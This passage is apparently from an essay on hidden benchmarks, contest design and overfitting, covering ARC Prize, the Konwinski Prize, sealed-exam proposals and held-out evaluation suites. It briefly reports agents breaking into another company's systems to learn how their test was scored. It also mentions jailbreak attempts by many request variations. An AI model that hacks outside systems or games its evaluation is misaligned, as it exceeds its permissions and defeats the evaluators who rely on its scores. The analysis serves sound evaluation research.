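The leaderboard was a more likely source of overfitting. According to the LLM-Merging competition's *Competition Rules*, teams could submit as many entries as they liked, and the organisers would score them once a week. Weekly scoring limits how often a team can react to its scores but not how many versions it can compare, so a team could still pick a version that had scored well by luck. The second hidden set deals with this problem because nobody can choose an entry by its scores on tasks the organisers haven't run yet.

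But the hidden tasks may not have been very new. The organisers said they would not collect any new datasets, so they had to choose from existing ones, as in 2023. Li, Zhu and colleagues also announced in *LLM Merging* that the held-out tasks would be multiple-choice, so teams knew the format. The models that the rules suggested merging included small add-ons trained on HellaSwag, GSM8K and several of the GLUE tasks. If HellaSwag was among the hidden tasks, a team could have done well on it just by including the add-on trained on it. Choosing which models to merge is a legitimate part of merging, but this kind of success is weak evidence that a merged model can do something none of its parts could. Multiple-choice questions are also a poor test of chat and tool use, two of the skills the organisers wanted a merged model to have.

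Jisheng Fang won first prize, ahead of Yinuo Zhang and Zixiang Di. The conference programme gives no scores, and we would need each team's results on both hidden sets to tell whether the leaderboard predicted the final ranking.

### Revealing tasks late, or before they exist

The organisers of BabyLM, a contest to train language models on little text, revealed some tasks two weeks before the 2024 deadline, so it measured quick adaptation as well as generalisation.

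An early look at the tasks lets teams find faults in their software before the deadline. This matters because more than half of the entries in the 2023 fine-tuning contest did not run when the organisers first tried them. However, organisers can get most of the benefit without revealing anything. Cruz and Aji suggest a compulsory dry run, in which each entry must read an input and return an answer in the right format. A dummy task would be enough to test this.

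The Konwinski Prize tested systems on problems that did not exist when teams handed in their entries. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, offered a million dollars for an open system that scored 90 per cent at fixing software problems reported on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Teams in the first round submitted their final entries in March 2025, and the organisers then built the test only from problems reported after that date. The winning entry scored 7.5 per cent.

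Leading systems scored around 75 per cent on SWE-bench Verified at about that time, but the difference does not measure contamination. The Konwinski entries ran offline on limited hardware, and the new problems may have been harder than those in SWE-bench Verified, which people had checked and filtered.

The timing prevents two kinds of cheating. Somebody can leak tasks to a team if organisers write them before the entries are frozen, and organisers who write them afterwards can favour an entry they have already seen. In the Konwinski Prize, the organisers used problems written by other people and determined which were eligible by date. They therefore could not try out the test on people or balance its difficulty beforehand, and they had to wait months for enough material. Everyone also knew that the task would be fixing GitHub issues, so the contest tested systems on new examples of a known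 task, not on new tasks. It would be hard to find a similar supply of entirely new kinds of task that nobody had to design.

### Hiding models instead of tasks

In the E2LM contest at NeurIPS 2025, participants wrote the tests. TII's *NeurIPS 2025 E2LMC* (2026), an account by the organisers and the winning teams, explains that ordinary benchmarks reveal little about small models early in training. On MMLU, for instance, such models score about 25 per cent, no better than guessing. The organisers asked for science benchmarks on which scores rise smoothly as a model learns.

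The organisers judged these benchmarks by running them on *checkpoints*, copies of a model saved at different points in training. They gave participants checkpoints from six models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, and withheld others to discourage overfitting. Half of a benchmark's score depended on how smoothly results rose over training. Another 40 per cent depended on how much better a model trained on scientific text did than one trained on general web text, and the last 10 per cent on whether the benchmark ranked models consistently.

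After every submission, the organisers showed each team its score on all the checkpoints, including the withheld ones. Twelve teams made 136 working submissions, or about 11 each. The withheld checkpoints were only semi-private, because nobody could download them but teams could keep whichever benchmark scored best on them. TII mentions no separate set for the final ranking.

The winning methods make this concern more serious. Team Morai started from MMLU, measured how much each model's probability for the correct answer rose between its first and last checkpoints, and kept the half of the questions with the largest average rise. This increased the benchmark's total score from 0.72 to 0.80. Team Noor kept only questions on which confidence in the right answer trended upwards. If we select questions because certain models improved on them, those models will show a clear improvement on the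 selected questions, and part of that improvement may be noise that would disappear with other models.

Assuming the withheld checkpoints came from the same training runs, they would have been a weak safeguard even if nobody had seen their scores, because neighbouring checkpoints from one run are nearly the same model. Withholding whole models, preferably ones trained on different data, would be a much better test of whether a benchmark is useful to other people. Morai's results are somewhat encouraging, because the scientific content part of the score also rose, from 0.4 to 0.6, even though the filter did not select for it directly.

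### A sealed exam, step by step

Cruz and Aji propose combining several of these protections in a single event, modelled on school olympiads. Nobody has run it yet. Their plan for a first trial has seven steps:

1. The organisers publish a syllabus that sets out the input and output formats, the limits on time and length, what counts as a frozen entry, and how they will score and report results. In the paper's example, a model gets up to 12,000 characters of input and 30 seconds per item, and must answer in at most 1,000 characters.
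2. For four to six weeks they invite outsiders to propose difficult tasks, without saying which types of task they want. Proposers explain how to score the task and why its data is fresh, and in the simplest version of the rules they may not enter a model themselves.
3. A small committee spends about four weeks choosing tasks that need different abilities. It searches for overlap with public data and looks for ambiguous questions and loopholes in the scoring.
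4. The committee encrypts the questions and scoring code in one archive and publishes its hash.
5. Teams have another four to six weeks to enter. By the deadline they hand over a model that the organisers can run, or promise not to change the version behind their API.
6. The organisers run every entry through the same harness over one or two weeks. If they discover a fault in the scoring, they announce it, fix it and rerun everybody.
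7. They publish the results for each task and, two to four weeks later, the tasks, scoring code and harness.

A *hash* is a short string of characters that a standard program computes from a file. Changing even one letter of the file produces a different hash, and nobody can work back from the hash to the file. When the organisers release the archive and its key, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the tasks are the ones they sealed. The organisers therefore cannot swap in tasks that suit a favoured entry after seeing the entries. A matching hash does not show that the committee kept the tasks secret or chose them fairly. If the organisers correct the scoring program, it will no longer match the hash, so they need to publish both versions.

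Most parts of Cruz and Aji's design are old. They mention TREC, a series of information retrieval contests that has long used surprise topics and central judging. They add secret task types and a single harness that runs every entry.

They list private testing as a remaining threat, because a team can still test many variants and enter only the best one. This seems much less harmful in a sealed exam than on Chatbot Arena, because the team has no scores on the sealed tasks when it chooses, so it can't pick a variant that happened to get lucky on them. But the organisers would need to limit each team to one entry, or a company could enter 27 variants and advertise the winner.

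A more serious weakness is the small number of tasks. Cruz and Aji recommend five to ten for the trial, with 100 to 500 items each. In the earlier invented comparison of systems A and B, ten tasks with 500 items each would estimate A's lead only to within about 7 points either way. Cruz and Aji acknowledge that rankings from so few tasks may reflect which tasks the committee happened to include, and recommend reporting separate results for each task. Separate results help readers see the problem but don't make the overall ranking more precise.

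### What secrecy costs

An exam with secret task types puts specialised systems at a disadvantage. The best translation program would come last if the exam included no translation. Cruz and Aji intend the exam to supplement ordinary shared tasks, which reward such specialisation. The result is unfair only if people treat it as a ranking of how useful the systems are.

Secrecy also makes mistakes in the tasks harder to find. Cruz and Aji cite work on GSM8k-Platinum, a corrected version of the public arithmetic benchmark GSM8k. On the original, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a 405-billion-parameter Llama model made the same number of errors. On the corrected version, Llama made eight times as many as Claude. Faulty questions had hidden most of the difference between the models, and researchers could correct those questions because the benchmark was public.

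There may be a similar problem in ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize lists ten models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at exactly 98.5 per cent, and none higher. So many different models are unlikely to reach the same top score by chance, so they are probably all failing the same one or two of the 100 semi-private puzzles. Those puzzles could have a wrong answer in the key, allow a second reasonable answer, or just be very hard for this generation of models. Anyone could investigate this in an afternoon if the puzzles were public, but at the moment only the organisers can.

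Outsiders can't settle which of ARC-AGI-3's sets of games is harder. The paper that introduced the benchmark describes the public games as deliberately easier than the hidden ones, but ARC Prize's testing policy states that the public games are harder and that systems should score higher on the semi-private ones. GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower on the semi-private games, which fits the paper's description better, but one model's scores on so few games are weak evidence.

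Organisers can partly make up for the lack of outside inspection by testing hidden tasks on people. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle was solved by at least two members of the public working independently. This rules out impossible puzzles and wrong answers in the key, but some puzzles could still have a second defensible answer.

The rest depends on trusting the organisers. Cruz and Aji want separate groups to set the rules, choose the tasks, run the entries and write the report, so that no one group controls the whole process. ARC Prize accepts donations from AI companies, including some whose models it tests, and publishes a list of donors. Staff and board members with an interest in a company take no part in decisions about testing it, and three outside academics review the general method but not every result. These rules are sensible, but they protect better against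 favouritism than against honest mistakes.

After the contest, the organisers have to decide how much to release.

| What they release | What outsiders can check | What the organisers can use again |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | Every task and its scoring | Nothing |
| A random sample of tasks | The sample, and roughly how common faults are in the rest | The rest |
| Nothing | Only patterns in the published scores | Everything, until it leaks |

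Cruz and Aji choose the first option and accept that each exam uses up its tasks, although they suggest keeping a small bank of unreleased items for later years. Good tasks are hard to write, and this approach requires task authors to write new ones for every exam, in confidence and for an event that is still unproven. ARC Prize releases none of its hidden puzzles and replaces the benchmark with a new version about once a year.

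More organisers should release a random sample of their hidden tasks after a contest. If an organiser releases 20 of 100 tasks, and outsiders examine them carefully and find no faults, they can be 95 per cent confident that at most 12 of the 100 are faulty. The organiser keeps the other 80 for the next round. For this to work, the organiser should publish a separate hash for each task in advance, because outsiders can't check a single hash of the whole archive until every task is public. Few contests have 100 tasks, though, and releasing two tasks out of ten reveals little about the other eight.

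### How hidden tasks leak

Hidden tasks leak most slowly through repeated scoring. Contest entrants can make a great many runs against an interim set, as Nguyen and Trinh did on ARC-AGI-2's semi-private puzzles. Commercial companies get far fewer scores, because ARC Prize normally tests each configuration of a model once and tells companies not to expect repeated rounds of feedback. It lists seven Google models released between 21 July and 12 November 2026, some of them tested at several levels of reasoning. Google would not learn much about the 120 puzzles from a few dozen scores.

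Publishing a benchmark reveals its format, even if the test tasks stay hidden. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after ARC-AGI-3's format was public, so the company could have trained it on similar puzzles without seeing the hidden ones. Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, compared with 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6. But on Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, its score was statistically indistinguishable from those of Kimi K3 and the older Fable 5. We would expect this if part of the gain was specific to ARC-AGI-3, although the two benchmarks may also require different skills.

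To limit leaks through companies' APIs, ARC Prize requires every company whose models it tests to agree to *zero data retention*, meaning that the company keeps no copy of the prompts or answers. ARC Prize still expects some leakage over time. It ranks contest entries on the fully private set, which only a few trusted parties can access and which *ARC Prize 2025* describes as "theoretically free from leakage".

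ARC Prize also watches the gap between public and semi-private scores, because a narrowing gap may mean that the semi-private puzzles have leaked. This is a weak test, since the gap also narrows when models become good enough to solve nearly everything in both sets, as has now happened with the older benchmarks. A company that trains on many similar puzzles will also raise both scores together. Comparing scores on the semi-private and fully private puzzles would be more informative, but testing a commercial model on the private puzzles would mean sending them to its maker, so they would no longer be private.

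ARC Prize also uses the gap when independent developers ask it to verify a result. On ARC-AGI-2, it accepts a new score only if the public and semi-private scores are within 3 points of each other. That limit is very strict for sets of 120 puzzles each. If the puzzles were independent draws, a system that could solve 75 per cent of such puzzles in either set would miss the limit by chance about 60 per cent of the time. Land's solver, with a gap of 3.2 points, would narrowly fail. The limits for the other two versions, 10 and 15 points, are more realistic.

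### The disagreement over Fable 5

In June 2026, ARC Prize's retention rule came into conflict with a new Anthropic policy. On 9 June, Anthropic began keeping all prompts to its most capable models, and their outputs, for 30 days, even for organisations that previously had zero retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests, such as when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one will work. By default, no employee can read the stored text. A small group of approved reviewers can read it in certain cases, such as when an automatic system flags it, and a log that they can't alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

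*Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 under these terms. ARC Prize said it would publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions. Some other evaluators also withheld their private prompts.

Anthropic changed the policy less than three months later, after complaints from business customers in regulated industries such as banking and health care. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that the company promised a system that would keep the monitoring data in cloud storage the customer controls. Until that was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5.1 with zero retention. Anthropic also said it had never wanted the data for training and never trains on business customers' data without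 explicit permission.

ARC Prize now lists Fable 5 at 98.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, but gives no score for ARC-AGI-3. It does not say when it tested the model or on what terms.

Both positions were reasonable. The extra risk to the puzzles was probably small, because storing text for 30 days is different from training on it, and coloured grids are unlikely to set off a filter for cyberattacks. But ARC Prize can't check from outside whether a company keeps a promise of zero retention, and it would have struggled to insist on that promise with other companies after making an exception for Anthropic. Storage under the customer's control seems a good solution for benchmarks too, since Anthropic could look for misuse without holding its own copy of the puzzles.

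Fable 5 also made it hard for testers to know which model had answered. Anthropic's filters screened every prompt for certain subjects, including cybersecurity and biology. In the company's own apps, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered any prompt that the filters caught. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded the switch in a separate log rather than in the answer, so testers had to search for it. Through the API, Fable 5 refused such prompts unless the tester had asked for Opus 4.8 to take over. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.2 per cent when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that the filters caught, and 55.6 per cent when testers counted refusals as wrong.

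Cruz and Aji worried about undisclosed routing behind an API. Routing that Anthropic did disclose still changed a score by almost 38 points. In a sealed exam, the organisers would need to decide beforehand how to count refusals, because they can't know which secret tasks will trigger a company's filters. They would also need to record which model produced each answer.

Agents that can use tools may search for scoring material. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in August 2026 that a group of agents had broken into another company's systems mainly to find out how their test was scored. Organisers therefore need to keep answers and scoring code on machines that the tested system can't reach. Hidden tasks can also leak out during a test. ARC Prize keeps web search off during its tests because a model that searched for help with a hidden puzzle could put the puzzle on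 the web.

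## How participants and laboratories prepare for tasks they cannot see

A team can create a substitute for the hidden tasks by setting aside some of its own development tasks. Training on hundreds of other tasks, as Birbal's makers did, may help a model with the hidden tasks, but it doesn't show which of several variants will do best on them. Comparing variants on the published tasks, as nextAI did, mostly shows which one suits those tasks.

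### Leaving out one task family at a time

Statisticians have long used cross-validation, in which they fit a model to most of the data, test it on the rest, and rotate. A team can do the same with whole groups of tasks:

1. Sort the development tasks into families by the skill and answer format they require, adding public datasets if there are too few families.
2. Tune a variant on every family except one. A variant here means the whole recipe, including the training data, the prompts and the harness.
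3. Score the result on the family left out.
4. Repeat until each family has been left out once, and average the left-out scores.
5. Choose the variant with the best average, tune it again on all the families, and submit it.

The team should combine the left-out scores the same way the organisers will combine the task scores. In the 2023 contest, for instance, that would have meant using a geometric mean.

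In the invented results below, variant A trains on thousands of examples of each development task and uses a separate prompt for each task. Variant B trains on a broader mixture of instructions and uses one general prompt.

| Score (%) | Summarising | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | Filling in forms | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 46 | 42 | 55 | 41 | 46 |
| A, tuned on all four families | 72 | 70 | 78 | 68 | 72 |
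| B, tuned on all four families | 66 | 64 | 72 | 62 | 66 |
| A, tuned on the other three | 41 | 44 | 58 | 37 | 45 |
| B, tuned on the other three | 52 | 49 | 62 | 45 | 52 |

A team that looked only at development scores would submit A, which leads by 6 points. But on families left out of the tuning, A trails B by an average of 7 points and does slightly worse than the untuned model. B leads by 11, 5, 4 and 8 points on the four left-out families, which gives a 95 per cent interval of about 2 to 12 points for its average lead. The uncertainty is probably larger than that, because the tuning runs share most of their data.

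The procedure takes a lot of computing time because each variant needs four tuning runs. Comparing 20 variants takes 80 runs, and at 24 hours each, the limit in the 2023 contest, they would take nearly three months on one graphics card. Most teams would have to use shorter runs and hope that the variants rank in the same order as they would in full runs.

The strictness of the test depends on what the team leaves out. *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions* (2021) distinguishes between leaving out a single task, every task made from one source dataset, and a whole category of tasks. Leaving out a single task is the weakest test, because a similar task may remain in the training data. Tasks made from the same texts should also go into the same family, for the reason given earlier for Super-NaturalInstructions.

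### Where the procedure fails

Leave-one-out testing works poorly with few task families. *LatentGym* (2026), a testbed for agents that learn from experience across tasks, has four environments, including hangman and a word-ladder puzzle. Its leave-one-out experiments train on three and test on the fourth. With so few environments, a single unusual one can determine which variant scores best. Each model also trains on only three-quarters of the environments that the final model will train on, so the left-out scores may underestimate the final model's performance.

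Families that share a format cause the opposite error. If the team treats multiple-choice questions and true-or-false claims as separate families, a variant trained on one will do well on the other because it has learned to reply with a single label. That result is weak evidence of how it will do on a hidden task that requires a paragraph. Related skills can cause a similar problem. *ArgBench* (2026) fine-tunes models on all its argumentation tasks except one, so other tasks that test the same skill can remain in the training data. It also fine-tunes models on the target task itself, which is useful because it shows roughly how much a model could gain from full preparation.

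A held-out group of tasks can also influence which version of a model researchers keep, even if none of its data is used for training. *LLMs that Understand Processes* (2025) divides tasks about business processes into three groups, trains on two and tests on the third. But it uses validation data from the third group to decide which saved version of the model to keep, so that choice is fitted to the group used for testing. Validation data from the two training groups would have avoided this.

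Rotating the held-out tasks is difficult when people write prompts by hand, because someone who has already seen the summarising tasks can't forget them when it is their turn to be held out. *Large Language Models for Automated Cross-Domain Machine Learning Task Type Identification* (2026) rejects cross-validation partly for this reason, and partly because redoing the manual work for every rotation would take too long. It uses 20 per cent of its datasets to develop prompts, 20 per cent to choose a configuration, and 60 per cent for one final test. A team in the same position could set aside two or three task families at the start and never rotate them.

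Finally, a team can overfit to the left-out scores by using them too often. In the earlier example of 20 equally good variants, the best would look about 5.6 points better than average over four left-out families. The remedy is to keep another set that influences no decisions. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which describes a language model for Tamil, records whether each set of test prompts inspired training data, helped to choose between versions, or did neither. The model's developers kept one set of 100 prompts away from every model until they had frozen the final version, and stored only the prompts' hashes with the project's files.

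### Prompts chosen with too much help

Developers often overlook the examples they used to choose a prompt. A *few-shot* test is meant to show whether a language model can pick up a new task quickly, from only a few worked examples. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) pointed out in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* that researchers had often used many more labelled examples to choose the prompt's wording and other settings. They called this *tuned* few-shot learning. In *true* few-shot learning, the developer has to make every choice using only the few examples.

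Perez and colleagues tested nine models, from 82 million to 175 billion parameters, on questions about 41 kinds of fact, such as where somebody was born. They had about 12 candidate prompts for each kind and used five examples to choose between them. They chose using cross-validation, which predicts each example from the other four, and a related method based on how well the model compresses the answers. The chosen prompts scored 5 to 7 points below the best ones, which the researchers identified from many held-out examples. Choosing this way closed only 20 to 40 per cent of the gap between an average prompt and the best.

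For most of the models, a prompt chosen by cross-validation beat the average prompt only about 56 per cent of the time, so the method was little better than picking at random. Using 40 examples instead of five made no clear difference.

Perez and colleagues seem to have identified the best prompt by its accuracy on the same 120 examples they used to report its score. If so, part of the 5 to 7 points is luck. But developers who tune a prompt and report its score on the same examples benefit from the same luck, so their scores still overstate how well the model would do on a new task.

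Other settings were just as hard to choose. ADAPET was then the leading few-shot method on the SuperGLUE language tasks. It averaged 77.2 with the best training settings and 73.0 with settings chosen by cross-validation on 32 examples. Choosing them at random would have given 73.9. Two older methods had scored 74.1 and 76.8, so some of ADAPET's apparent progress came from its extra validation examples.

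The models tested were from 2021, and the effect sizes are probably different now. The accounting problem remains, and a hidden task is usually stricter still because the team has no examples of it. Perez and colleagues thought it more promising to choose settings using data from other tasks, as teams do when they leave out task families. They also recommended counting every example that influenced any choice, and suggested that benchmarks keep large test sets private.

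### Separate development and unseen suites

Laboratories that train models for general use rarely have time to hold out each task family in turn, so some set aside a fixed group of benchmarks instead. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) describe an early and unusually open example from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. They divided their benchmarks into a development suite and an unseen suite. Both suites covered the same skills, except that the unseen suite had no safety tests. They did not look at scores on the unseen suite while building the models.

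They also designed the unseen tests separately, with plain instructions closer to what a user would write, so both the questions and the prompt format were new.

Tülu 3 starts from Meta's Llama 3.1. The model goes through instruction tuning, then *preference tuning*, which trains it to favour the better of two answers, and then reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. For each skill, the table shows how many points the stages after instruction tuning added on one development benchmark and one unseen benchmark.

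| Skill (development / unseen benchmark) | 8B development | 8B unseen | 70B development | 70B unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (MMLU / GPQA) | +2.3 | +3.8 | +4.2 | +4.7 |
| Reasoning (BBH / AGIEval) | −1.9 | +3.1 | −0.7 | +1.8 |
| Mathematics (MATH / DeepMind Mathematics) | +12.2 | +3.1 | +9.3 | +0.1 |
| Programming (HumanEval / BigCodeBench) | −2.3 | −4.1 | −0.5 | +9.4 |
| Exact instructions (IFEval / IFEval-OOD) | +9.6 | +6.7 | +1.1 | +1.0 |
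| Average | +4.0 | +2.5 | +2.7 | +3.4 |

On average, the gains carried over, but more than half of the larger model's average gain on unseen benchmarks comes from a programming test with only 148 problems. The clearest failure is in mathematics, where the larger model gained 9 points on MATH and nothing on the unseen DeepMind Mathematics. Lambert and colleagues blame the answer format. MATH often requires LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, and the models had started using it everywhere. On DeepMind Mathematics, this disrupted their reasoning and made their answers harder for the scoring program to extract, so the models may have improved at mathematics more than their unseen score suggests.

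Lambert and colleagues also retrained the smaller model without particular parts of its instruction data, which is better evidence of what each part contributed. Removing the mathematics data lowered the score by 8 points on MATH and by 9 on DeepMind Mathematics, so the data helped just as much on the unseen benchmark. Removing the synthetic examples written around invented personas lowered the score on IFEval, a development benchmark, from 72.8 to 53.6. It barely changed the score on IFEval-OOD, a similar benchmark with different instructions, which was 17.6 with the persona data and 18.0 without it.

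The institute used a similar split for a later family of models. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) used 43 tasks to guide the training of the base model and held back four benchmarks, which they did not run before release. They collected 23,000 scores from 70 outside models and grouped the development tasks that ranked these models similarly. They then moved some tasks by hand so that each group had a single format. A contest team could form its task families the same way if it can find published scores for enough models on its tasks.

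Most of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model's improvement over its predecessor, OLMo 2, carried over to held-back benchmarks in mathematics and programming. In mathematics, it led by 8.0 points on the development tasks and 7.6 on the held-back DeepMind Mathematics benchmark. In programming, it led by 19.2 points on the development tasks and 13.6 on the held-back one. Its lead over Marin, another open model, shrank from 12.6 points on the development mathematics tasks to 2.9 on DeepMind Mathematics, but this isn't good evidence of overfitting because the benchmarks differ in difficulty.

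The held-back benchmarks were partly familiar to the developers. The institute already knew from Tülu 3 how its models went wrong on DeepMind Mathematics. BBH, a set of reasoning problems held back from the base model, is also in the suite for the finished models, so it was hidden for only part of the work.

For *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), the institute again held back benchmarks until release. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a small model with a fully auditable training run and compares it with OLMo 2, using OLMo 2's headings for development and held-out benchmarks. Whether a benchmark is held out for the new model depends on what its own developers looked at, not on the heading it appears under.

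*Apertus 1.5* (2026) compares gains on development and held-out benchmarks for two open models from a Swiss project. The developers never used the held-out benchmarks to choose between versions, and they stopped counting a legal exam as held out because they had trained on a small part of it. The stages after instruction tuning raised the smaller model's development average by 7.7 points and its held-out average by 3.5. The larger model gained 9.0 and 3.2 points.

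A little under half of the smaller model's gain carried over to the held-out benchmarks, and about a third of the larger model's did. Overfitting may explain part of the shortfall. But the later stages also deliberately trained some skills that the development suite tests, such as chatting well and following the project's own charter, and held-out benchmarks that test other skills would not measure those gains.

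### New constraints for models tuned to old ones

IFEval tests whether a model obeys exact constraints that a short program can check, such as mentioning a word at least three times. It has only 25 types of constraint, and developers have trained on them heavily. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench, which has 58 new types, such as writing two statements for every question. IFBench adds these constraints to 300 previously unpublished requests from real users. Many models scored above 80 per cent on IFEval, but GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50 per cent on IFBench.

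Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval. The gap alone doesn't show this, because they deliberately chose difficult constraints. The persona experiment is stronger evidence, at least for Tülu 3, since the same data helped with the old constraints but not new ones.

IFTrain adds 29 further constraint types for training, none of which overlap with either benchmark. Each training request combined up to six constraints drawn from IFTrain and the IFEval types, and models were rewarded for satisfying them.

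| Model | IFEval before | IFEval after | IFBench before | IFBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, after preference tuning | 81.1 | 92.2 | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 74.7 | 89.1 | 31.3 | 45.9 |
| OLMo 2 Instruct | 61.7 | 74.5 | 16.7 | 44.6 |

All three models improved much on constraints they had not trained on, and Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 gained more on IFBench than on IFEval. Adding more of IFEval's constraint types to the training data helped mainly on IFEval. Varying the numbers inside a constraint also helped. A model trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse on limits of 1 to 20, while training on a wider range that included the test range worked about as well as training on exactly that range, or better.

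A development benchmark can also exaggerate the difference between methods. When both methods started from the same model and prompts, reinforcement learning scored 10 points higher than further preference tuning on IFEval (89.7 against 79.7). On IFBench it led by only 1.3 points, which could easily be chance with 300 requests.

Pyatkin and colleagues also left one category of IFEval constraints out of training at a time. Leaving out changes of case or checkable formats barely affected the IFEval score, whereas leaving out length limits or keywords lowered it most. But the model had less to learn about case and format, since it already scored 83 and 94 per cent on them before this training, compared with 69 on length and 79 on keywords. The small effects are therefore weak evidence that skill with case and format carries over from other constraints. The reported scores also cover IFEval as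 a whole, which dilutes any loss in the missing category.

The training lowered Tülu 3's score on AlpacaEval, which compares the general quality of answers, from 33.5 to 21.3. In one example, a model had to solve a problem about flower prices while including certain words, and it only repeated the words. Adding a reward for general quality brought AlpacaEval back to 31.6, but IFBench fell to 30, so most of the gain on new constraints disappeared. A Qwen model trained in the same way without any earlier instruction tuning did even better on IFBench, at 53.7, but solved only 15.3 per cent of GSM8K's arithmetic problems. A team that held out only one family of tasks, and happened to choose following exact instructions, would have picked that model.

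IFBench uses new constraints in an existing kind of test. *LIFT* (2026) points out that each IFBench constraint applies to the whole answer, and it adds constraints on content and constraints that apply to only part of an answer. The MathIF benchmark changes the task instead. According to *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026), MathIF attaches 15 IFEval-style constraint types to mathematics problems.

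Comparing IFBench scores between reports is risky. Ettinger and colleagues give Olmo 3.1 Think, a reasoning model, 68.1 per cent, while *Apertus 1.5* gives the same model 23.0. A difference that large must come mostly from how the two teams ran or scored the test.

The scores within *Apertus 1.5* are easier to compare. Its developers trained the models on the constraint types from both IFEval and IFTrain. The smaller model beat its predecessor by 18.7 points on IFEval and 15.6 on IFBench, so most of the improvement extended to new constraints. The larger model gained 22.7 points on IFEval but only 5.0 on IFBench. The two models scored within a point of each other on IFEval, but the larger one scored almost 10 points lower on IFBench.
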